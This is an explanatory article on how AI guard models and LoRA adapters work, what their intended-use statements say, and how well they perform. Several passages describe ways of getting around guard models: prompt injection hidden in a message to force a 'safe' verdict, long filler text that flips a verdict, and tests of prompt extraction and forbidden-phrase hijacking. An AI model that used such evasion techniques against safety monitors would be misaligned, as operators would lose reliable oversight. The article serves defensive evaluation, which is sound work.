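# Intended-use limits on AI safety models and adapters: what they say, what happens outside them, and how attacks break them

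## What guard models, adapters and intended-use statements are

A guard model is an AI model that classifies the inputs or outputs of another AI system, usually as safe or unsafe. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how an existing language model behaves on one task. Developers publish many guard models and adapters for anyone to download, and the documentation often includes an intended-use statement, which describes what the component is and isn't for. Some statements are strict. For example, IBM permits users to run its Granite Guardian models only to score text with a yes or a no. Most guard models are language models trained to answer in a word or two, but they can still write other things, which helps explain why a developer would set such a rule.

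### Where a guard model sits

An input guard checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, the one that does the work the user asked for, and an output guard checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. The two positions catch different failures, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis made with the chip maker NVIDIA. An input guard can stop an attempt to manipulate the main model, and blocking early saves the cost of running that model. An output guard catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products screen only one side, and a single guard model can also score the message and the answer in one call.

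Every check takes time, which is one reason guard models tend to be small. An input check can often run alongside the main model, but an output check may force the operator to hold the answer back until the guard model has finished checking it.

### From language model to classifier

Most guard models now follow the design of the Meta model presented in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023). Developers at the time could use tools made for moderating online comments, such as the Perspective API. Inan and colleagues found these a poor fit because the tools enforced one fixed policy, ran only as hosted services, and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an AI system providing it.

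A guard model or adapter is trained from an existing model, called its base model. Llama Guard's base model is Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. Meta's red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand, and the researchers trained Llama 2 further on three quarters of them. The training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight processors.

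The researchers turned classification into text completion. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so they put each case into a fixed template with four parts: a list of forbidden content categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI system's messages, the conversation itself, and the required form of the answer. The model continues this text with the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In a harmless example from Meta's model card for Llama Guard, a user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux, the assistant explains the command, and the verdict is "safe".

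Llama Guard is meant to judge content only against the categories listed in its template, so that an operator can change them. To train it to do this, the researchers took some harmful examples, deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

Without the extra training, Llama 2 produced no usable verdicts, only malformed output, when given the same kind of template. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. This measure falls when harmful examples are rare, which explains part of the drop, since only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic. Llama Guard still scored higher on ToxicChat than the moderation services of the day.

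Later guard models use the same idea with different templates. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) takes a text and one stated policy, and outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the text violates the policy. Others return a short block of structured data, or separate judgements on the request and the answer. When Artificial Analysis compared current guard models, it ran each one with the prompt format its developer documents. A guard model's prescribed mode is the template, input type and output type that its developer supports.

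### How a score becomes a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A guard model that answers yes or no therefore supplies more than the answer. The operator can read off both probabilities and compute a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here "yes" means the text violates the policy. *ShieldGemma* gives a slightly more general formula with two adjustable constants, which pull scores towards one half as they grow. At the settings Google used for its benchmarks, the formula reduces exactly to this ratio. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) first adds up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants among the 20 most probable tokens, so that "Yes" and "yes" count together. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies Google's formula to images.

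Suppose a guard model reads the question about killing a Linux process and gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the message correctly passes. A second message asks for something dangerous in polite language, and the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.60. Its score is 0.25, so it also passes, which is a false negative because the guard has let harmful content through as safe. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the dangerous message but also flag the Linux question, a false positive. No threshold classifies both messages correctly, because the harmless one scores higher than the harmful one.

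The ratio uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and ignores every other token. If someone sends text in the wrong format, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.003 and "no" 0.001, and put the other 99.6% on words that would begin an ordinary reply. The score would still be 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident verdict. The template makes the score meaningful because it makes "yes" and "no" the likely next tokens. The output format matters for the same reason. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out that some guard models write their verdict as a line of tags that starts with the word "Safety:". The probability of that first token doesn't indicate whether the content is safe.

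Real guard models face the threshold trade-off in a severe form. Padhi and colleagues measured how much harmful content their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, caught in a pool of public benchmarks when they fixed the share of harmless content that it wrongly flagged. It caught 67.6% of the harm at a false-positive rate of 10%, 29.0% at a rate of 1%, and 7.2% at a rate of 0.1%. If those rates held for 10,000 messages of which 100 were harmful, the operator would see roughly this:

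| False-positive rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 32 | 990 |
| 1% | 29 | 71 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 93 | 10 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3, also with 8 billion parameters, had the same problem in the same test, catching 64.8%, 32.0% and 3.3%. The best row for an operator depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses to avoid flagging legitimate users, while a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms.

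A threshold chosen in advance can also miss its target error rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models as email classifiers and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. The usual ways of setting the threshold missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and with one model the actual rate was around 4%. Conformal calibration, a method with a statistical guarantee, stayed within the target. Verdicts with high confidence scores can also be wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the wrong verdicts that guard models gave with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models in the comparison, had a substantially higher rate of these errors than the paper's own model.

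Some newer guard models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, but they still face a trade-off between catching harm and avoiding false positives. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce the share of harm caught at strict false-positive limits. A plausible explanation is that after reasoning to an answer, the model gives its final "yes" or "no" with near certainty, so few scores fall in the middle range where adjusting the threshold would change the verdict.

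### Adapters

Llama Guard is the result of retraining a whole model. Most adapters instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources and was introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers, called its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, stored as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A layer that used to compute Wx for an input x now computes Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

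B and A hold far fewer numbers than the full matrix because each has one short side. In GPT-3, the large OpenAI model on which Hu and colleagues tested the method, one such full matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 12,288 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer. Across the whole model, with only some of the matrices adapted, the file a developer has to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

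Users can add BA to W once and then run the model at its normal speed. They can later subtract BA and add a different adapter. Because using an adapter requires the base model, they can also run the base model without any adapter. Although the developer trained the correction on a single task, a standard LoRA layer applies it to every input, including those outside that task, so the arithmetic doesn't restrict an adapter to its intended use.

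### Model cards

Intended-use statements usually appear in the model card, a short document released with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* after researchers found that commercial systems, including face recognition, failed for some groups of people and that buyers had no way to know this beforehand. Their card has nine sections. The "Intended Use" section covers primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. Another section includes the decision threshold.

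Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope field. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", and another refers users with colour photographs to a different classifier. Both warn well-meaning users who might pick the wrong tool. The model card template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) also asks for potential misuse cases under the same heading. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) treats out-of-scope use and malicious use as separate themes and finds them about equally common, with counts of 87 and 82. *Building Trust* (2024) observes that the intended-use section covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. The "how" may be the most important of the three for a guard model, because its scores depend on the prompt template.

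It is hard to say how many cards contain such a statement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 99.6% had one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards, whereas a manual inspection in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found the field missing from 99%. The samples differ, and the standards probably do too. One team may count a passing remark about limitations, while another looks for a completed field. *Learning From the Best* (2026) only searched for keywords about intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, and even by that loose test just 12 of 18 popular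 cards passed.

### Out-of-scope use, misuse and attack

An out-of-scope use is any use that the intended-use statement excludes or does not cover. Such a use may be innocent. For example, a developer who needs a small chatbot might prompt Llama Guard for conversation without having read its model card. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may produce unethical or unsafe language when used this way, mainly because it had no safety training for chat.

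Misuse is out-of-scope use by someone who wants a harmful result. A person could download the same weights because that safety training is missing, and ask for text that a commercial chatbot would refuse to write. The prompts might look much like the innocent developer's, though the purpose is different. Inan and colleagues foresaw this and hired outside testers, who found no risks beyond those of the base model. This is only limited reassurance, because the base model is the pretrained Llama 2, without the safety training of a chat model.

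An adversarial attack can succeed even when the operator follows the intended-use statement. Suppose a bank runs Llama Guard in front of its customer chatbot as the statement specifies, using the correct template and reading only the verdict. A customer could still hide an instruction to the guard inside an ordinary-looking message to try to make it return "safe". This is called prompt injection, and Inan and colleagues concede that Llama Guard may be susceptible to it. A stricter statement would not have helped, because the attacker never agreed to follow it.

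A component can fail by giving a wrong verdict or by writing harmful text itself. A wrong verdict is either a false negative or a false positive. The guard model has then written only "safe" or "unsafe", and the damage depends on what the main model does next or on which legitimate user's request is blocked. Harmful text can come from a component that someone tries to use as a chatbot or deliberately misuses. The bank is much less exposed to this because it reads the verdict and shows customers none of the guard's output. Its main worry is a false negative. Innocent out-of-scope use can also produce wrong verdicts. Meta trained Llama Guard on English examples and does not guarantee adequate performance in other languages, so an operator who screens messages in Thai may get unreliable verdicts.

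A developer can prevent one of these failures without preventing the other. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images that generates no text. A small classifying layer on top of the base model returns only the probability that an answer is harmful. Used as designed, ResponseGuard therefore cannot write anything harmful, but it can still misclassify an answer. On a benchmark of harmful responses, its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, was 77.3 out of 100, slightly higher than that of a larger guard model that reasons first.

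## IBM's Granite Guardian and the rule that it only score yes or no

Unlike ResponseGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian family of guard models can write text, and IBM relies on a written rule to keep users from using it that way. IBM released the first version in October 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download the weights. The main model, which has 8 billion parameters, judges whether a message or an answer is harmful, whether a user is attempting a jailbreak (a trick to get a model past its safeguards), and whether an answer agrees with its source documents.

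Padhi and colleagues made the first version by retraining a chat model, Granite 3.0 Instruct. They took opening messages from a public dataset of conversations, collected answers from three language models, and had three annotators label each of 7,000 message-answer pairs. They then ran a partly trained guard on more pairs and had annotators label 1,000 for which its predictions were least certain. They filled the gaps with synthetic examples, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

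### The scope of use, clause by clause

Each model card has a "Scope of Use" section. In the card for the current version, IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the section opens with the rule that the models "must only be used strictly for the prescribed scoring mode". In that mode, the model receives a specified template and outputs yes or no.

Unlike most intended-use statements, IBM's specifies how to run the model and puts comparatively few limits on what it is used for. Operators can write their own criteria, and one of IBM's examples asks whether every line of a poem starts with a capital letter. IBM also tested version 4.1 at picking the best of several candidate answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, where it scored 70.29 overall against 68.67 for the best of four rival models. Picking answers is not safety screening, but it follows the rule because the model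 still scores text against a yes-or-no criterion.

IBM warns that any deviation from yes-or-no scoring may lead to "unexpected, potentially unsafe, or harmful outputs", but gives no example, rate or explanation. The warning could refer to a meaningless verdict or to dangerous instructions, and an operator would need very different precautions for each.

According to the next sentence, adversarial attacks may cause the same behaviour. Operators can't prevent that by following the rule themselves, because attackers choose what they type. In IBM's benchmark results, with the risk set to jailbreaking, version 3.0 caught all the jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot messages, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024), a hosted copy of IBM's card. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* gives 84% for the next version. But people wrote those prompts to fool a chatbot, not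 a guard model, so even the perfect score is weak evidence about attacks designed against Granite Guardian.

IBM then lists the risks that the model can assess: general harm, social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour, jailbreaking, answers that stray from their sources or from the question, and faulty function calls (the commands that an AI agent sends to other software). Sexual content is in the scope of use for 4.1, but IBM no longer includes it among the ready-made definitions earlier in the card, so an operator who wants to screen for it may have to write the definition.

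Custom criteria "require testing", and benchmark results show why. In one test, the model judges whether an answer obeys several formatting instructions at once. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true "yes" cases and on true "no" cases, so guessing gives 0.5. Version 3.3, which already accepted custom criteria, scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. Version 4.1 scores 0.844 on the same test but only 0.706 on another with human labels, so custom criteria still need testing.

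The last two clauses concern language and speed. IBM trained and tested the model only on English. It recommends the main models for work with moderate cost, speed and volume requirements, such as monitoring and spot checks, and suggests smaller models where the requirements are stricter. The smaller model it names, Granite-Guardian-HAP-38M, recognises only hate, abuse and profanity, so a busy chat service can't use it to stop jailbreaks in real time.

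### From version 3.0 to version 4.1

The central rule has hardly changed since 2024. The sentences in NVIDIA's copy of the 3.0 card are the same as those for 4.1, apart from the spelling of "behaviour". More has changed around the rule:

| Version | Change to the scope of use | Who inserts the template | Output limit in IBM's sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Original text | IBM's software | 20 tokens |
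| 3.1 | Adds faulty function calls | IBM's software | 20 tokens |
| 3.3 | Adds a warning about written reasoning | IBM's software | 2,048 tokens |
| 4.1 | Shortens that warning | The caller | 2,048 tokens |

IBM also made the rule more prominent. The 3.0 and 3.1 cards listed business applications under "Intended Use" and put the rule much further down. The 4.1 card puts the rule under that heading, near the top.

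At the same time, following the rule became more work. Up to version 3.3, the caller named a risk and IBM's software built the template. According to the 3.1 card, if the caller named none, the software used the definition of general harm. In the sample code for 4.1, the caller writes out the instruction, the criterion and the scoring rule, and adds them as the last message of the conversation. A caller who leaves this message out may send the model a conversation without asking it to judge anything.

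Granite Guardian 4.1 came out in April 2026 as a direct replacement for the 8-billion-parameter version 3.3, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. It remains the latest version, because IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announced new language and speech models in August 2026 but no new Guardian.

Pages that distribute or document the model leave out parts of the statement. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, keeps the yes/no rule and the language limit but drops the warnings about attacks and written reasoning. It also offers ready-made commands for running six other applications on the guard model, including the coding agent Claude Code. A coding agent has to write plans and programs, which is outside a yes/no scoring mode. Ollama probably adds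 these commands automatically to any model that can call tools. IBM's own documentation site demonstrates the written reasoning at length but also omits the warning about it.

### One request with and without the template

NVIDIA's copy of the 3.0 card includes an example request. A user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink, and an AI system suggests ten things, including rotten eggs and a used diaper. The operator wants to know whether the answer is harmful.

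IBM's software inserts both texts into the template. The first sentence gives the model the role of a safety agent that must decide whether the assistant's message is harmful. The question and the answer follow between two markers, then the definition of the risk between two more. The last line is an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No".

All of this goes into a chat model's slot for the user's message. During training, Padhi and colleagues put the correct verdict in the slot for the assistant's reply. Each classification is therefore a single exchange in which the user asks a question in a fixed form and the assistant replies with one word. In the example, the word is "Yes" with a score of 0.924, which means that "yes" is about 12 times as probable as "no". Version 3.1 gives 0.995 for the same texts.

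The score measures how sure the model is that the definition applies, not how bad the content is. But IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* describes scores from 0.8 to 1.0 as a high-impact risk that the operator should flag or restrict, which would include a prank with rotten eggs.

If a programmer bypasses the template and sends only the user's question, the model no longer receives the safety role, the definition or the demand for "Yes" or "No". It receives a question in the user's slot and an empty slot for the reply, which is the input that Granite Instruct learned to answer helpfully. The model might still output "No" because of its training, but the word would no longer answer any particular question. It might also refuse, or write its own list of smelly objects, producing the text that it was supposed to judge.

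Several training choices make the last outcome plausible. Padhi and colleagues tried both the raw pretrained model and the chat model as starting points, and chose the chat model because it made a better classifier. They suspect its earlier safety training had already taught it to tell desirable content from undesirable. They also kept its chat format and used a very low learning rate, so much of its ability to converse probably survived. Every reply in the guard training was a verdict, so the model got no practice there in refusing harmful requests, and whatever caution it inherited may have weakened.

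### What software can enforce

An operator can enforce most of the rule without relying on anyone to read it. The strictest method is to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the position of the verdict and pass on nothing else, so that no text the model generates can reach a user. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small Russian and English guard model whose default settings come close to this by stopping it after one token. Its documentation also explains how to permit only the two verdict tokens.

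Restricting a model to a verdict makes its output safe to display, but the verdict can still be badly wrong. Oblakov and colleagues imposed the same restriction on their base model, Qwen3-0.6B, before any guard training, and it missed 93% of the harmful requests in their main Russian test. The finished guard missed 11.4%, but the two used different prompts, so training may not account for the whole gap.

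Reading only the probabilities of yes and no can also hide a mistake. If a programmer forgets the template and the model replies with a paragraph, anyone who reads the output will notice, and the sample code for version 3.0 labels any reply other than yes or no as "Failed". But an operator who looks only at the score sees an ordinary number. If neither word is ever among the 20 most probable tokens, that code gives both the same tiny placeholder value, so the score is exactly 0.5. IBM's explainer treats scores between 0.4 and 0.7 as possibly sensitive content for review, so a message that the model never judged could be sent to a human reviewer as a borderline case.

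The operator can easily catch misleading scores by adding the probabilities of yes and no before using the ratio and checking that the sum is close to 1. In the earlier example of a misleading score of 0.75, the sum is 0.004, so the model would almost certainly have output something other than yes or no.

Ready-made software can handle some of this work. Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* documents a wrapper that accepts a criterion and turns the verdict into true or false. The wrapper assumes that "yes" means a violation, so users have to phrase their criteria that way. This is easy to get wrong with version 4.1, where "yes" only means that the text meets the criterion. Blocking on "yes" works for "the text contains a threat", but for "every line starts with a capital letter" it would reject the poems that follow the rule.

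Software enforcement protects an operator's users from the operator's own guard model. None of these measures stops someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person can delete the restriction along with the template.

### Thinking mode

Since version 3.3, Granite Guardian has had a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before giving a yes or no verdict. The operator has to let the model generate free text in this mode, up to 2,048 tokens in IBM's sample code. The prescribed use therefore now includes output beyond the yes or no.

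IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025) warns that this reasoning may contain unsafe, inappropriate or misleading content, and advises users to validate any output before relying on it. For 4.1, IBM dropped the advice to validate and shortened the warning to one sentence. It says that the reasoning may contain unsafe content and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached the verdict.

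One of IBM's examples shows how a problem can arise without any attack. The model checks whether a message contains personal information, and the message contains a made-up social security number. The model correctly answers yes, but first copies the number into its reasoning. If an operator logs the reasoning, the log will contain the information that the check was meant to catch.

Software can contain most of this by discarding the reasoning and keeping only the verdict. The sample code for 4.1 does this but is less strict than the code for 3.0. It returns whatever text is between the score tags, without checking that it is "yes" or "no". If the tags are missing, perhaps because the reasoning ran past the limit, it returns nothing, and the operator has to decide whether to block the message or let it through.

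Thinking improves accuracy too little to justify the trouble. On IBM's safety benchmarks, version 4.1 has an average F1 score of 0.78 with thinking and 0.79 without it. On the formatting test, it scores 0.827 with thinking and 0.844 without. Thinking improves checks of answers against source documents by less than half a percentage point. The other benefit is that a human reviewer can read the justification, but this is less useful if the justification may not be the real one. Leaving thinking off looks like the better default for harm detection, and Mozilla.ai's wrapper does so.

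### English only

The English-only clause looks overcautious given the results on GuardBench, a benchmark for guard models that includes tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built it from 40 datasets. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% overall. The NVIDIA and Meta guard models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project at IBM, credits the underlying language model, which could already handle other languages before the guard training in English.

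However, IBM Research gives only overall scores, so an operator can't tell how often the model makes errors in Italian. A model can do very well across 40 datasets and still be mediocre in one language. The results make it likely that the guard training carries over to some extent, but the four languages are all closely related to English or share much of its vocabulary, and there is plenty of text in each of them online.

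Languages further from English are a harder test. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) has 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The general part uses 600 pairs of prompts and answers translated from existing English benchmarks and corrected by native speakers. For the second part, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local topics. The third part contains requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country, such as articles that present a taboo as acceptable.

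Granite Guardian was not among the models they tested. The others did worse outside English almost everywhere. For prompts, the average area under the precision-recall curve fell by 5.7 points out of 100 on the general part, 6.1 on the local topics and 5.4 on the taboos. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The averages conceal a wide spread:

| Guard model | General prompts, English | General prompts, South-East Asian languages |
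|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 75.8 |

A guard's good score in English therefore doesn't predict how much its score will drop in other languages. Granite Guardian might resemble the first row or the last, and only a test would show which. Tasawong and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1, compared with the usual 0.5. An operator who extends a guard to a new language should probably retune the threshold too.

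Scores for prompts fell by about 36 points between the general part and the taboos, and the drop was just as large in English as in the other languages. Some of it may come from the measure, which falls when harmful examples are rarer, and the third part has many ambiguous prompts that the researchers counted as safe. But missing knowledge of local norms is also a likely cause. An English message about a Thai custom satisfies IBM's language clause, but the model may still misjudge it. All 18 annotators whose details Padhi and colleagues list were from the United States, so this is worth testing even where every customer writes in English.

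### HiveTraceGuard-Pro and its error rates

HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian and English guard model with one-token output, came out in September 2026. Oblakov and colleagues list the uses they have not validated, rather than prescribing one mode and warning about everything else. They have not validated the model for other languages or for monitoring AI agents over several steps. They add that it handles only text, gives no categories or explanations, and makes no legal judgements. They describe its verdict as one input to a moderation policy, which leaves the decision to the operator.

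They also give error rates at the threshold they ship. On their main Russian test, the model flags 7.0% of harmless messages and misses 11.5% of harmful ones. An operator can use these rates to estimate workload. If the rates held for 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the model would raise about 690 false alarms and miss 11 or 12 harmful messages. An operator can't calculate this from the F1 scores on IBM's card, because many combinations of false alarms and misses produce the same F1. Padhi and colleagues published such rates for version 3.0, but IBM has not included them in the scope of use.

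Oblakov and colleagues also acknowledge that their figures are unstable. The false-positive rate is 1.6% on plainly written requests but 56.3% (40 of 71 safe replies flagged) on a set of replies held out until the model was finished. This small set is unusual because its safe replies continue role-play from jailbreak attempts without containing anything harmful. Still, an operator whose chatbot plays characters would do better to plan around the higher figure.

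According to the statement, the tests also differed from the recommended use. In normal operation, the model receives a chatbot's reply marked as the assistant's message, but for nearly all the published results on replies, the researchers marked it as a user's message. The format the developers recommend for checking replies therefore remains almost untested.

Both statements provide similarly little information about attacks. IBM warns of them but doesn't measure them. Oblakov and colleagues tested eight fixed ways of disguising text, such as typing Russian with the wrong keyboard layout, but no adaptive attacks against the published weights. In one exploratory trial, the model labelled a harmful request safe when it was accompanied by roughly 80,000 tokens of filler, about twice the length they had verified. They therefore recommend a length limit. To meet it, the application has to cut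 from the middle of the conversation, because the policy is at the start of the prompt and the message to be judged is at the end.

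## OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, tested in the chat use its maker advises against

IBM warns that Granite Guardian may produce harmful output outside its scoring mode, but gives no rates. OpenAI tested its own open guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as chatbots, which it advises against, and published the rates. It released both models in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. They have 117 and 21 billion parameters and are based on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's general-purpose open models.

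In its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI says the models are intended for safety work and recommends the base models for everything else. It tells operators to use only the harmony format, OpenAI's template for marking the role of each part of a prompt, because the models don't work correctly without it. The sample commands on the same page nevertheless include a question about the capital of France, probably because Hugging Face generates them automatically.

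### A policy written by the operator

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that most safety classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under it. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the policy itself along with the content, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. A video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could write one on fake reviews.

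Operators can also edit Llama Guard's categories or give Granite Guardian custom criteria. But gpt-oss-safeguard has no default list of categories, so the operator sets part of its scope each time it runs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announced ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Adding one of these policies changes what the guard screens for without changing its weights. OpenAI can't test every policy operators will write, so operators have to do much of the testing themselves.

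In the prescribed mode, the system message contains the policy and the user message contains the content. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The policy should also specify the exact output format, which can be a single 0 or 1, or a structured record with the violated rule and a short reason.

A guard that accepts a written policy may not follow it closely. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the violated rule from each policy, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, another guard that takes written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 82% when it reasoned first. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but an operator could run the same check on it with a few dozen examples.

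### What 46% accuracy means

OpenAI's main accuracy test puts several policies in one prompt and counts a text as correctly classified only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger guard and 43.6% for the smaller one. Their base models scored 32.5% and 32.1%, and gpt-5-thinking, a far more capable general model, scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that OpenAI modelled the guards on, scored 52.2%.

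These figures look worse than they are. A guard that gives the right verdict 93% of the time under any single policy, with independent errors, would get all of ten policies right only 48% of the time (0.93^10). OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so nobody can calculate the accuracy per policy. Like an F1 score, the measure doesn't show how much harmful content the guard would miss.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, used a similarly strict measure and did report the number of rules. Their benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with policies of increasing difficulty, and a model must name exactly the rules that a conversation violates. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did:

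| Type of policy | Average rules | Safeguard-20b | Safeguard-120b | Safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| Similar rules in invented terminology | 33 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Both guards almost always failed once rules depended on each other. The larger guard regained most of the performance it had lost on exceptions when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant context for it. It therefore seems to struggle mainly with combining rules rather than understanding each one. An operator could split up a long policy in the same way, but this would need many more calls to the model. OpenAI also warns that each additional policy in a prompt reduces accuracy slightly.

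Even with one short policy, a reasoning guard isn't always the best choice. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Reasoning is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI first runs small classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine.

### The chat tests

Because the weights are open, anyone can run the guards as chatbots, so OpenAI tested whether they met its safety standards in that use and compared them with the base models. The results also bear on how much of a chat model's caution remains after a developer turns it into a guard, a question IBM left open for Granite Guardian.

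On OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored at least 0.955 in every category, never more than three percentage points below their base models. The score is the share of replies that another language model did not grade as unsafe. But OpenAI's recent models all do so well on this set that it no longer distinguishes between them.

A newer set, the production benchmarks, uses longer conversations that resemble real use. Each guard scored lower than its base model in nine of the eleven categories, though OpenAI describes the results as minor degradations in some categories and improvements in others. The average fall was small, about three points for the larger guard and two for the smaller, but some individual falls matter. When users expressed an intention to self-harm, the larger guard gave unsafe replies 13.6% of the time, compared with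 5.0% for its base model. The smaller guard gave unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing 34.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for its base model, but its score for sexual content involving minors improved from 0.866 to 0.967. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The larger guard matched or slightly beat its base model in all four categories. The smaller guard did worse than its base model in all four, and its share of unsafe replies to requests about non-violent crime rose from 4.0% to 8.4%.

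The largest falls came in tests of the instruction hierarchy, a ranking that decides which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. The system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's. OpenAI trained the guards on examples of such conflicts. In the tests, a user tries to extract the system prompt, to obtain a password, or to make the model say something that a higher-ranking message forbids. Higher scores are better:

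| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase protection, developer message | 0.661 | 0.439 | 0.909 | 0.789 |
| Phrase protection, system message | 0.793 | 0.642 | 0.912 | 0.807 |
| Hijacking by prompt injection | 0.639 | 0.512 | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| Password protection, developer message | 0.946 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Password protection, system message | 0.947 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
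| Extraction of the system prompt | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.993 |

OpenAI's table of phrase and password results labels two columns "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b". The last column must be the smaller safeguard model, which comes last in all of OpenAI's other comparisons.

The guards protect passwords about as well as their base models, but users can more easily get them to say a forbidden phrase. When the developer's message banned the phrase, the smaller guard said it in 56% of tests, compared with 34% for its base model. This weakness is more worrying in a guard than leaking passwords, because an attacker usually wants a guard to output a particular word, such as "safe", rather than reveal a secret. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the drops in performance.

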